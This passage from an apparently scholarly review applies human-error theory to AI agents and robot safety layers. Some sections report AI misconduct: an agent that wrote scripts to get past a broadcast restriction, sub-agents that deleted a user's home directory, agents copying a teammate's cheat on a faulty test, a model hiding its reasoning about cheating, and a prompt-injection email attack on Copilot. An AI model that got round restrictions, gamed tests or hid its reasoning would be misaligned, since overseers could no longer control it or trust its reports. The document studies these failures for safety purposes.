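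Before each action, the experimenter told the participants that it was pretend and would hurt nobody, then gave them a minute to think about it. The researchers measured how much the participants' blood vessels narrowed, which is part of the body's negative response to stress. Their measure, total peripheral resistance, is average blood pressure divided by the heart's output and multiplied by 80. The table gives the average change from each person's resting level.

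| Group | While contemplating the action | After the action |
|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend attacks | 75 | 47 |
| Watched pretend attacks | 34 | 10 |
| Performed harmless actions | 29 | −28 |

The gap was already there in the first minute of waiting, before anyone had done or seen anything. In that minute, the average rise was about 90 for the people who were going to attack and about 30 for each of the other groups.

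People who performed the mock attacks reacted more strongly than people who watched them. Both groups might have imagined a real wound when they saw a rubber knife held to a throat, so if the reaction came only from imagining the victim's pain, they should have reacted about equally. Doing the act therefore seems to matter in itself.

The data are noisy, though. The study lost 33 participants' physiological readings to equipment faults and other problems, and the spread among individual readings was as large as the averages. Performers and watchers also reported equally bad moods afterwards. And performers differ from watchers in more than their arm movements, since they may feel responsible or worry about looking cruel. So the experiment is good evidence that people are averse to *doing* such things, but weaker evidence that the look and feel of the movement causes the aversion.

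The link to moral judgement is even weaker. In a companion study, people whose blood vessels narrowed more during stressful mental arithmetic gave lower ratings to pushing one person off an overloaded lifeboat to save the rest. The correlation was −0.31 among 51 people, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation, and it disappeared when the researchers asked for a yes or no answer. In the main experiment, people with stronger bodily reactions again gave stricter answers to moral dilemmas, but people who had just performed the attacks answered no differently on average from people who had cut the cardboard loaf. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) cite other experiments in which changing people's emotions did change which acts they considered permissible.

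### Judging while busy

Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, proposed that fast emotional reactions lead people to reject harmful acts, while slow, controlled thinking leads them to accept such acts for the greater good. If so, a distraction should interfere mainly with acceptance. In *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment*, Greene and colleagues (2008) gave people dilemmas such as whether to smother a baby whose crying would lead enemy soldiers to it and the people it is hiding with. Some participants also had to watch a stream of numerals and respond whenever a 5 appeared.

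The distraction slowed down people who approved of the harmful act but not those who rejected it, as Greene expected. But it didn't make approval less common, which Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* calls puzzling. Greene and colleagues suggested that people were determined to "push through" the distraction, but the article points out that this makes sense only if they already knew which answer they wanted to reach. It also offers another explanation for the delay. Working out how to save the most lives involves numbers, and so did the distraction, so people may just have had to recheck their counting. Repeating the experiment with a stream of letters or colours would test this explanation.

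Later work has given the theory little support. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* compares about 1,100 people, some of whom had to answer quickly and some after a delay. The hurried group chose the greater good in 48.6% of dilemmas and the delayed group in 45.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant and ran against Greene's prediction. A smaller experiment with a mental load also found no significant effect. According to Patil et al. (2021), the evidence that reasoning leads people to approve the greater-good choice is far less consistent than the evidence that emotion leads them to refuse it.

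Bago and De Neys challenged the idea that slow thinking corrects a fast refusal. In the four studies of *The intuitive greater good* (2019), participants answered each dilemma twice, first under time pressure while doing a memory task, then with no time limit. In more than 70% of cases, people who ended up choosing the greater good had chosen it from the start, whereas they should have begun by refusing if Greene was right. Bago and De Neys conclude that people have fast intuitions on both sides, and that the answer depends on which is stronger. *Dual processes and moral conflict* (Białek and De Neys, 2017) found that people who refused to do harm were also sensitive to the good they were giving up, and that a mental load did not reduce this sensitivity.

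The two-answer method shows when an answer appeared, but not how the person reached it. Quinlan and Cohen (2025) argue more broadly, in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, that dilemma experiments can't test the theory because researchers assume it when they label the answers. Researchers usually count "pull the lever" as utilitarian reasoning and "do nothing" as a refusal on principle. But if people split evenly, half of them may be calculating and half obeying a duty, or everyone may be guessing.

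That criticism weakens Cushman's experiment less, because it measured a bodily reaction as well as a choice. But it makes the dilemmas poor evidence that people store constraints in fast thinking and override them in slow thinking. Even if people do this, the override isn't necessarily an improvement. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, warns against assuming that an answer is right because someone deliberated to get it.

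### When a lie pays

*Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis et al., 2019) asks whether people are more honest when they have no time to think. It gives the example of a customer who buys a $3 coffee with a $5 note and receives $17 in change. Earlier research supported both answers. People told to lie take longer to answer than people told to tell the truth, so lying seems to require effort. But resisting temptation also requires effort, and the customer has to resist keeping the extra money.

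Köbis and colleagues pooled 73 experiments with 12,711 participants, all of whom could gain by cheating. In some tasks they rolled a die in private and were paid according to the number they reported, and in others they could exaggerate a test score or mislead another player. The experimenters compared a control group with a group they had pushed towards intuition, for instance with a deadline, a number to memorise or a tiring task beforehand.

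When the victim was abstract, such as a research budget, the odds of lying were 46% higher in the intuitive group than in the control group. If half the control group lied, about 59% of the intuitive group would have. The two groups lied about equally often when the victim was a specific person, such as another participant. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people have quick impulses both to take the money and to avoid hurting anyone, and that these cancel out when lying would hurt a specific person.

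This explanation is reasonable but goes further than the data. Only 16 of the 73 experiments had a specific victim, and the difference between the two kinds of victim just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052). The difference was much clearer in the seven most precise experiments, which included about a third of the participants. In those, acting on intuition raised the odds of lying by about 57% with an abstract victim and lowered them by about a third with a specific one. But all four of those experiments with a specific victim came from Valerio Capraro and his collaborators, so the lower odds of lying could reflect their methods.

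Köbis and colleagues also pooled 50 experiments on how much people lied. Intuition again increased lying only when the victim was abstract, but just five experiments had a specific victim. Published experiments were more likely than unpublished ones to have significant results, and smaller experiments tended to show larger effects. Another review, *The truth about lies* (2019), found publication bias in almost all measures of dishonest behaviour. *The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research* advises caution about relying on the field's results at all, following a series of fraud allegations and retractions.

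### What habit and reasoning miss

Habit gives false alarms. Cushman and colleagues' volunteers knew that the knife was rubber, but their blood vessels still narrowed. Habit also misses harms that don't look like harm. Cushman and colleagues point out that signing a torture order, or pressing the button that releases a bomb, has none of the sights and movements that people have learned to associate with a victim's distress. The nurse may be unable to tell a resident a direct lie and yet feel nothing as she crushes a tablet into his dessert, because she has made hundreds of desserts without upsetting anyone. The results on abstract victims, if they hold up, fit this pattern, since an abstract victim such as a research budget shows no distress.

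A rule can cover some of these cases. If the home forbids staff to hide medicine in food without a doctor's written order, the nurse doesn't need to feel uneasy about hiding it in the dessert. But she does need to remember the rule and recognise that it applies, and people can fail at either. Whoever wrote the rule also has to have anticipated this kind of case.

By reasoning from consequences, people can find a harm that nobody has felt or written down. But they can also reason towards a conclusion they have already reached. In *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task*, a preregistered study of 1,686 people, a mental load made participants less able to give reasons for their moral judgements but did not change the judgements. This suggests that at least some of the reasons people give are not the basis for their judgements, and it fits the suspicion that people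 often justify what they already think. However, the load may only have made it harder to put reasons into words.

If people can find reasons for a judgement they have already made, they can presumably find them for something they want to do. The direct evidence is thin. In Capraro's experiments, people lied to another person more often when they had time to think, which could mean that they used the time to find an excuse, or only to work out what they would gain by lying. When the victims were abstract, time to think seems to have made people more honest. Hare's advice doesn't depend on settling this. The nurse should decide what she thinks about hiding tablets when no resident is refusing one and she has nothing to gain from the answer.

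## Which of these failures should we expect in artificial agents?

Reason classifies errors by whether a person fails to carry out an intention, forgets it or forms a bad one. Many artificial agents have something comparable to an intention. A robot's planner stores a plan before the controller executes it, and a language-model agent usually writes out some reasoning before it calls a tool, so an observer can compare what the agent set out to do with what it did. Several research groups have used this resemblance to apply his scheme to machines, though it fits some kinds of failure much better than others.

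### Mistakes in an aircraft's automation

Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, applied Rasmussen's three levels to automation in aircraft and cars. They put sensors and continuous control, such as an autopilot holding a course, at the skill-based level. In their scheme, logic that checks for certain conditions and then starts a programmed action belongs at the rule-based level.

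Their main example is MCAS, a system on the Boeing 737 MAX that lowers the nose when the aircraft is close to a stall. The original version acted when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and a sensor reported that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It then trimmed the nose down for 8.5 seconds, and repeated this for as long as the conditions held. In the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, the sensor reading was false. The initial fault was at the skill-based level, but the next failure was what Reason calls a rule-based mistake, because MCAS did what its designers had programmed it to do in a situation they had not planned for.

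A person watching the same sensor could have worked out that it was broken, because it reported a steep angle from the start of the flight while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. This is knowledge-based reasoning, and van Paassen and colleagues found none of it in the automation of the time, including advanced self-driving systems. That finding no longer holds for AI in general. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites formally verified work by AI on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about how fluids flow. No stored rule could have supplied that work.

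Boeing revised MCAS so that it now acts only if two sensors agree to within 5.5 degrees and it has not already acted during the same event. The revision deals with this kind of sensor fault, but a rule in code can only allow for exceptions that somebody has thought of. A rest-hours rule in a care robot has the same weakness.

Van Paassen and colleagues also describe failures that have no counterpart in Reason's list, which covers the errors of one person. An automatic system can coordinate badly with its human operators, or several automatic systems can interfere with one another.

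### Tired nurses and overloaded models

*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) looks for counterparts in language-model agents to each of the "dirty dozen", twelve common causes of human error. The counterpart to fatigue is a task that needs more context than the model can process. A model's context is the text it can take into account at one time, and an overloaded agent may lose earlier instructions, including safety instructions. Distraction corresponds to inputs that draw the model's attention away from its policies. Social norms correspond to norms the model picked up in training that conflict with those policies.

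The comparison with fatigue describes the symptom correctly but suggests the wrong remedy, since a nurse recovers with rest, while an overloaded agent needs a shorter context or a fresh copy of its instructions. The list also sorts failures by cause rather than by level of control, so it can't show which layer will fail. Distraction, for example, could produce a slip, a lapse or a misapplied rule. Bellay and colleagues support their matches with examples but do not measure how often each cause occurs.

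They predict that an agent may reject a forbidden action at first, but then keep rephrasing essentially the same action until one version gets past the policy.

### Two models of making coffee

Well before language models existed, psychologists built programs that make human-like slips. In 2000 Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice published a computer simulation of a person preparing coffee. It stores routines in a hierarchy of schemas, much like Norman's. The simulation's schemas also gain activation from suitable objects nearby and lose it to rival schemas. When Cooper and Shallice disturbed this balance, for instance by adding random noise, the simulation left out steps, did them in the wrong order or used the wrong object.

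In 2004 Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut produced similar slips in a model without schemas. They trained a neural network to make coffee and tea. It chose each action based on what it currently perceived and its internal state one step earlier, and no part of it was set aside for adding sugar. When the researchers added noise to the internal state, the network tended to lose track of which task it was doing as it moved from one subtask to the next. After putting sugar in tea, it might add cream, because cream could follow sugar when it made coffee. With more noise, its behaviour became disorganised in ways that resembled the behaviour of some patients with brain damage.

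Cooper and Shallice think a routine needs a separately stored goal, because someone who finds the sugar bowl empty will open a packet instead, and the two methods have little in common except their goal. Botvinick and Plaut think a network can learn this goal structure from practice without storing it separately. Both models produce slips roughly like those people make, so the slips alone can't show which view is right.

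A constraint in orchestration code resembles a schema in Cooper and Shallice's model, because an engineer can find it, read it and check whether it is active. A constraint that a language model learned in training is probably more like the sugar routine in Botvinick and Plaut's network, spread across connections that are also used for other tasks. If so, a long or confusing context could weaken the constraint even though no component had failed. Their network was tiny compared with a language model, so the comparison is a reason to look for such failures, but it doesn't show that they happen.

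### Sorting agents' failures by level

Studies of failing agents rarely use Reason's terms, but their categories can often be translated into his. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) examined 142 failed runs by agents built on three OpenAI models. The tasks included changing airline bookings, handling shop returns and managing medical records. One of the models, GPT-4.1, failed 53 of the 150 tasks that the researchers analysed in detail. The table gives their counts for those failures, with the closest human error type added.

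| What went wrong | Failures | Closest human type |
|---|---|---|
| Had the right data but miscalculated or miscompared it | 14 | Slip |
| Lost track of its position, such as the current folder | 3 | Lapse |
| Misapplied a rule of the business | 4 | Rule-based mistake |
| Did not find all the information it needed | 13 | Knowledge-based mistake |
| Did not follow the user's instructions | 7 | Could be any type |
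| Ran out of turns or text allowance | 12 | None |

Slips and lapses make up about a third of the failures, knowledge-based mistakes a quarter, and rule-based mistakes less than a tenth. The rest, more than a third, don't fit clearly into any of these categories. These shares are rough because some percentages in the paper's text don't match its counts.

The failures also depend heavily on the tools. Ten of the 13 knowledge-based mistakes came from the medical tasks, where a tool returned only part of a patient's records by default and the agent often did not realise there were more. These ten failures disappeared after the researchers made the gaps visible, for instance by having the tool report the total number of records. Four medical runs then failed because the extra records used up the text allowance.

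Some airline agents made rule-based mistakes by changing bookings that the rules protected, and others by wrongly telling customers that they could not upgrade a ticket. A gate can block the forbidden change, but it can't correct the wrong refusal, because the agent never proposes the permitted action.

Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, collected 397 failure records from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults. Among the records that could be fully classified, failures while an agent was carrying out an action made up 65% of those from GitHub but only 14% of those from papers. Reasoning failures made up 11% of those from GitHub and 28% of those from papers. In terms of levels, programmers seem to meet mostly skill-based errors and researchers more knowledge-based ones.

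However, much of that difference comes from external causes, such as a service that was down, which account for 61% of the 771 execution failures on GitHub. The remaining 300 or so are roughly half of the 618 GitHub failures that Li and colleagues attribute to the agents. They warn that neither collection shows how common any failure is in use. Programmers file a report when a tool breaks, but they may never see a poor decision that the agent made. The scheme also has no category for rules, so we can't use it to test whether rule-based mistakes are rare.

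*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts ten types of failure into reasoning, control flow and action. In "action mismatch", the agent's action contradicts the reasoning just before it, which is close to Reason's definition of a slip. Overlooking information from earlier in the run is close to a lapse. Not following instructions could be a lapse, a mistake or a violation. The share of each type in the paper's 303 runs doesn't show how often agents fail in that way, because the researchers took successful runs and inserted the ten types in roughly equal numbers.

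Their results are more useful for showing how hard it is to diagnose an agent's failures. GPT-5.1, a model from 2025, read whole runs along with the list of failure types, but named the right type only 18% of the time and found the exact step in fewer than 4% of runs. The figures rose to 46% and 31% with a program that first broke each run into structured steps and checked for each type separately. Newer models may do better, but a complete record of what an agent did doesn't make the error obvious.

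### What the sorting cannot show

A wrong tool call, like a wrong dose on a chart, can have several causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that investigators need the agent's activity logs, its written reasoning and details of its tools to tell these causes apart. Public incident databases usually omit this information because it may be sensitive. Written reasoning also isn't fully reliable. The paper cites an experiment in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour.

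The choice of cases also distorts the shares. Song and colleagues recorded only the first decisive error in each failed run and ignored errors the agent corrected. People correct most of their slips, so if agents do too, this method undercounts slips. Coders also disagree about the categories. When a second person independently labelled 150 of Li and colleagues' GitHub failures, agreement scored between 0.65 and 0.71, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

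One collection, *Taxi* (2026), does give errors per step. It used a model to find small mistakes in 11,760 steps by agents that were checking software for security weaknesses. Depending on the family of models, the agents gave a tool wrong arguments, such as a file path that didn't exist, 7 to 19 times per 1,000 steps. They drew a conclusion from a failed or empty search at most 6 times per 1,000 steps. One agent, for example, announced that it had confirmed the vulnerability after its search failed. Wrong arguments, which resemble slips, were the more common error in all four families, as slips were in Reason's human figures. But an agent can make the other error only after a search fails or comes back empty, so these rates still don't show which kind of work is more error-prone. And an agent that gives a wrong path may not know the right one, which would make the error a knowledge-based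 mistake.

### Slips that recur

Kelly and colleagues give the clearest evidence that models fail at things they can do. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into 136 families of four closely related questions. In one question, the model sees some coffee mugs and has to say how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The researchers put each question to 18 models six times. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but the researchers estimated that, on average, these five would get every question in a family right four times in a row only 86% of the time.

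All five models could get at least one answer right in every family, so complete inability does not explain their errors. In that respect the errors resemble slips, but they were not random. If a model answered 97% of questions correctly and its errors fell at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97 to the power of 16). The actual figure was 86%, so the errors cluster on particular questions. Asking the same model again will therefore catch fewer errors than its single-try score suggests.

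The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so these error rates don't represent everyday use. People correctly answered 91% of the original questions, one from each family. Nearly three-quarters of the models' wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did with text. A care robot that misreads a medicine label may not be able to correct the mistake by reasoning more.

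### Forgotten instructions and ways round a rule

The most vivid cases of lapses and violations come from people who build agents. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 builders of software-engineering agents and surveyed 80 more. One interviewee described an agent that started several thousand sub-agents to share its work. The sub-agents' contexts overflowed, they lost their instructions, and they deleted the user's home directory.

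This is a lapse, and in one way it is worse than a human one, because something may remind a nurse of a missed dose, but a model can't recall an instruction that has dropped out of its context entirely. An instruction can also lose its effect while it is still in the context. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites a 2025 study of web agents whose success rates fell from as much as 40 to 50% on short tasks to below 10% when the same task came within a long history. The agents lost track of their objective and repeated themselves, even though the relevant information was still in the context.

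Another interviewee described an agent that ran into a restriction on broadcasting messages, spent nearly an hour writing scripts, found a vulnerability and bypassed the restriction. Bellay and colleagues had warned about this behaviour, except that this agent kept trying new methods instead of new wordings. The interviewee's account doesn't establish whether the agent recognised the restriction as a rule, which would make the bypass a violation, or mistook it for a technical fault.

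Both stories are second-hand and come without logs, so they show that such failures are possible but not how often they happen. In the survey, 81% of respondents rated it effective to enforce high-risk constraints below the level of the model's instructions, for example by intercepting tool calls. The respondents were experienced, but Lyu and colleagues did not test their opinion.

### Violations that spread

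*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents copy one another's violations. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. Passing that test required cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also ran networks of 256 agents without "accepted" labels. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

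These look like violations because the instructions stated the rule, but some may have been rule-based mistakes. Some agents wrote that the team's records suggested the approach was acceptable, and any that believed this were mistaken about whether the rule still applied. One experiment supports that reading. Of 68 agents that worked alone and were told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that were not told this and had an empty record. But permission can't be the whole explanation, because in another experiment 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, even though an AI reviewer had rejected that cheat in nearly every case. Vaid suggests that the record also gave agents a method that worked.

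Cheating didn't always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it isn't clear how often such a chain would start by itself.

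### Where the comparison breaks down

A second person catches some errors because people have different habits and knowledge. Copies of one model have the same training and are likely to share its blind spots. Even models from different companies have some of the same weaknesses. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on published psychology experiments, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to do well and badly on the same experiments, though this is only indirect evidence about safety checks. However, Vaid's AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, so a model with a separate task and a clean context can evidently catch some things that the working agents let themselves do.

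Reason's figures also come from situations that nobody had designed to cause errors, whereas agents face people who try to cause them. Ezell and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which testers used an email containing malicious instructions to extract a user's sensitive information. An error that occurs once in a thousand ordinary conversations may occur every time after an attacker finds what triggers it. The attacker doesn't have to lie. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) describes simulated users who let an agent's wrong assumption stand, which exploits the tendency of agents to settle on their first plausible interpretation.

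The most basic difference is that a language model may use the same network at every level, to interpret the request, apply the rules, plan and choose each tool call. Alfred's controller had a separate stopping routine, which still worked when the planner made a mistake. Song and colleagues found that the model could do the failed calculations and apply the business rules correctly when given them in isolation. They attribute the failures to distraction by the surrounding text. If they are right, the slips and the rule-based mistakes in the table above had the same cause, and one overloaded context could weaken several supposed layers of protection at once.

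### Predictions for each layer

The scheme predicts different failures for the care robot's three constraints. A speed limit in the controller is always in force, whether or not the robot remembers it, so it should fail mainly because of bad sensor readings or worn motors. A rest-hours rule in the sequencer should fail in situations the managers didn't foresee, and the log will show that the robot followed the rule. If a language model holds the constraint against deceiving residents, the robot could mislead a resident because it has the wrong information, because the instruction no longer affects its behaviour, or because it has found a way round the instruction.

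The evidence for these predictions is strongest for lapses and violations in language models and weakest for how often each layer fails. The predictions would be wrong if, for example, rules in code failed mostly through forgetting, or if models usually reported their own violations.

| Layer that holds the constraint | Expected failure | How visible it is | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
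| Controller | Slip-like fault: a bad reading or a worn motor makes the check miss a danger or react to nothing | False alarms are obvious at once; misses may show only on contact | A different kind of sensor; a comparison of commanded and actual movement |
| Sequencer | Rule-based mistake: the rule runs as written in a situation its authors did not foresee | Low, because the log shows the rule being followed | A person who knows the rule's purpose; tests built around exceptions |
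| Sequencer | Lapse: the stored record is out of date, or a routine skips a step | Low until something depends on the missing step | A scheduled check of the record against the surroundings |
| Deliberator | Knowledge-based mistake: a plausible plan rests on missing or false information | Low beforehand, because the reasoning looks sound | A reviewer with different information; otherwise the outcome |
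| Deliberator | Lapse: the constraint drops out of a long context or loses its influence | Very low, because the agent's reasoning may not mention it | A gate outside the model |
| Deliberator | Violation: the agent works round a constraint that it can still state | High in the action log if anyone reads it; uncertain in the agent's own report | A gate that every action must pass; a log the agent cannot change |

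## What can a constraint in the fast controller do, and how does it fail?

Allen, the first robot that Rodney Brooks built in layers, would sit in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then scurry away. Its lowest layer treated each sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance, and moved the robot in the direction of the total force. A separate reflex halted Allen whenever it was moving forward and something was directly ahead (Brooks, 1990, *Elephants Don't Play Chess*).

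The next layer up made Allen wander. About every ten seconds it picked a random direction, added this to the repulsive forces, and sent the sum to the motors in place of the lowest layer's command. Allen still avoided obstacles, but only because the wandering layer included those forces. Leaving them out would have disabled that part of the constraint. The halt reflex kept working whatever the upper layers commanded.

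Gat quotes Hartley, a critic who tried Brooks's approach and found that "Sometimes the low level should override higher levels". Hartley also found that very similar states of the world could mean different things in different contexts, as with the short sensor reading that may come from an obstacle or a ticket counter. The bottom layer, with the power to overrule everything above it, is therefore a good place for a limit that must always hold but a poor one for a limit that depends on context.

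### A limit that tightens with distance

Alfred's safety routine had one zone for slowing down and another for stopping. A control barrier function does the same job more smoothly and comes with a proof. The usual version follows Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, who had cars in mind. It has three parts:

1. Engineers choose a quantity h that is zero or more when the robot is safe and negative when it is not. For a robot that must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person, h is the distance minus 0.5.
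2. They require that dh/dt ≥ −αh, where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number. When h is large it may shrink quickly, and when h is zero it may not shrink at all.
3. A filter takes each command from the layers above and finds the closest command that meets this condition. A command that already meets it passes through unchanged.

Suppose the person is standing still and the robot approaches at speed v. The distance shrinks at v, so the condition becomes:

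v ≤ α × (distance − 0.5)

If α is 1 per second, the robot may approach at 1.0 m/s when it is 1.5 metres away, but at only 0.2 m/s when it is 0.7 metres away. If the planner commands 0.8 m/s, the filter leaves the speed unchanged at 1.5 metres and cuts it to 0.2 m/s at 0.7 metres. If the robot starts with a margin of 1 metre and always drives as fast as the filter allows, the margin shrinks to 0.37 metres after one second and 0.14 metres after two, but never reaches zero.

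The value of α determines how early the filter intervenes. Doubling it would allow 2.0 m/s at 1.5 metres and 0.4 m/s at 0.7 metres, so the robot would brake later and harder. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents this kind of tuning as an advantage over filters that typically intervene only at the boundary.

In outline, the proof is that h would have to pass through zero to become negative, and at zero the condition doesn't let it fall. This argument doesn't depend on where the command came from. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that engineers therefore don't have to repeat the safety proof when they change the main controller, and that a more complex controller doesn't make the proof harder. This is a big advantage for a robot whose planner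 is a language model, because its maker may replace the model several times a year.

The proof assumes that the robot can always carry out a command that meets the condition. A robot driving at the limit has to decelerate at α times its speed, which is 1 m/s² at 1 m/s in this example, and worn brakes may not be able to do that. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the crash, so engineers have to count such states as unsafe from the start.

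People who move make this harder. If someone walks towards the robot at 0.5 m/s from 0.7 metres away, and the constraint lets the gap shrink at no more than 0.2 m/s, the robot has to back away at 0.3 m/s or faster. If there is a wall behind it, it has no permitted command. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) notes that filters can have this problem whenever safety limits and motor limits conflict. The paper gives tests for ruling it out in advance, but only for systems with fairly simple mathematics.

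### When the sensor is wrong

The filter acts on the measured distance, not the true one. If the sensor reads 1.1 metres when the person is 0.7 metres away, the filter allows 0.6 m/s, three times the correct limit. If the error stays the same and the robot keeps driving at the limit, it will cross the real 0.5-metre boundary about 0.4 seconds later, still moving at 0.4 m/s. It will eventually settle 0.1 metres from the person, and its sensor reading will never have dropped below 0.5 metres.

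Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, produced this failure on a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle. They drove it at 1 m/s towards a line it was not supposed to cross. In a simulation with a constant error of 0.4 metres, it crossed the line after 3 seconds. The real vehicle, which estimated its position with a camera, crossed after 6.7 seconds, while its estimated position stayed on the safe side throughout.

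Their remedy is to subtract an allowance for the largest error the sensor might make. For the care robot, an allowance of 0.4 metres lowers the permitted speed at a reading of 1.1 metres back to 0.2 m/s. With this change, the real Segway stayed behind the line, and its computer could recalculate the command 250 times a second. But the allowance restricts the robot even when its sensor is right. The care robot could never come closer than 0.9 metres to a resident, which would make it hard to hand over a cup.

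The allowance also has to be large enough. Cosner and colleagues could set theirs because they had measured the true position with a separate motion-capture system, but a care home's corridors may produce errors that nobody has measured. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) analyses another robust version of the filter. Small errors leave its guarantee intact, but with larger ones the robot is guaranteed to stay only within a region somewhat bigger than intended. Stronger settings tolerate more error, though none helps if the sensor misses the person altogether. Settings that are too high make the commands swing sharply in response to tiny changes in the readings.

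### Handing over to a simpler controller

In the Simplex design, engineers pair a complex controller that they can't verify with a simpler one. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) traces the design to the 1990s, when engineers wanted to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment. The complex controller normally runs the system. A monitor tracks the system's state and switches to the simple controller when the state nears the edge of the region from which that controller could still recover. Engineers then need to verify only the monitor and the simple controller. According to *GURU* (2026), the pattern has since spread to flight control and spacecraft.

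Nesti and colleagues tested it on a rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s. A neural network steered the rover along a corridor about two metres wide. The monitor used distances from a lidar (a laser rangefinder) to define three zones. The simple controller capped the rover's speed at 1.5 and 1 m/s in the outer two zones and stopped it in the innermost. A person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again, which in effect added an escalation constraint to a hard one. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. A rover at top speed would travel about 30 centimetres in that time.

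The check can be much faster. On a balancing pendulum, the team's other test system, calculating whether the state was still recoverable took less than half a microsecond. Besanson gives a figure of tens of seconds for a call to a strong language model.

A safety layer can depend on an assumption about the untrusted controller, as the zones at the rover's sides did. Nesti and colleagues kept these zones small because wider ones would have caused many false stops in the narrow corridor. They considered this acceptable because the network could not command more than 1 m/s. They broke that assumption in a simulated cyberattack that doubled the network's output. The rover weaved from side to side and entered the slowing zones, but it still reached the end of the corridor without a collision or a stop. One successful run is weak evidence that the side zones were wide enough at 2 m/s.

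The neural network and the monitor also used distances from the same lidar, so a bad reading could mislead both. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) argues that anyone who relies on a Simplex design should examine its shared sensors, power and processors, and show that the monitor detects danger early enough for the simple controller to deal with it.

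If the monitor hands control back as soon as the danger passes, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which Hobbs and colleagues say can wear out motors and give passengers a rough ride. Designers can avoid this by keeping the simple controller in charge until some separate condition is met, or by blending the two commands.

### A fighter aircraft at its limits

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, took the blending approach on a modified F-16. Their system, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and calculates h, the smallest margin between the aircraft and any limit during the turn. The backup manoeuvre gets a share e^(−βh) of the control, where β is a constant, and the pilot gets the rest. The pilot therefore has nearly full control far from any limit and none at the limit. Guardrails simulates only one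 fixed manoeuvre for a fixed time, so the simulation can finish within the controller's deadline and doesn't have to be left to Gat's deliberator.

The team flew 14 test scenarios over five flights in September 2024, with a pilot who tried to break the limits. In one scenario the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and in others it had to stay on one side of an invisible fence or keep the force on the pilot between 0.2 and 4 g. The altitude limits and the fence held every time.

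The force on the pilot exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, even though the paper's introduction reports that Guardrails satisfied the constraints in all tests. Guardrails never commanded more than 4 g, but the engineers had used a simple model in which the aircraft's response never overshoots the command, and the real aircraft overshot it. A safety margin or a better model could have kept the force within the limit. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against the altitude floor, and Guardrails started to intervene well before it needed to.

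In some flights the aircraft lost speed rapidly. Singletary and colleagues suggest that limits on the angle of the nose and wings might help. Guardrails had no such limits at the time, and a barrier protects only the quantities that engineers have written into it.

### When stopping is dangerous

A wheeled robot's backup can usually be to stop, but an aircraft can't stop in flight, so it needs another safe behaviour, such as circling. A spacecraft might move into a safe orbit. Choosing the backup is harder when the right action depends on what else is happening.

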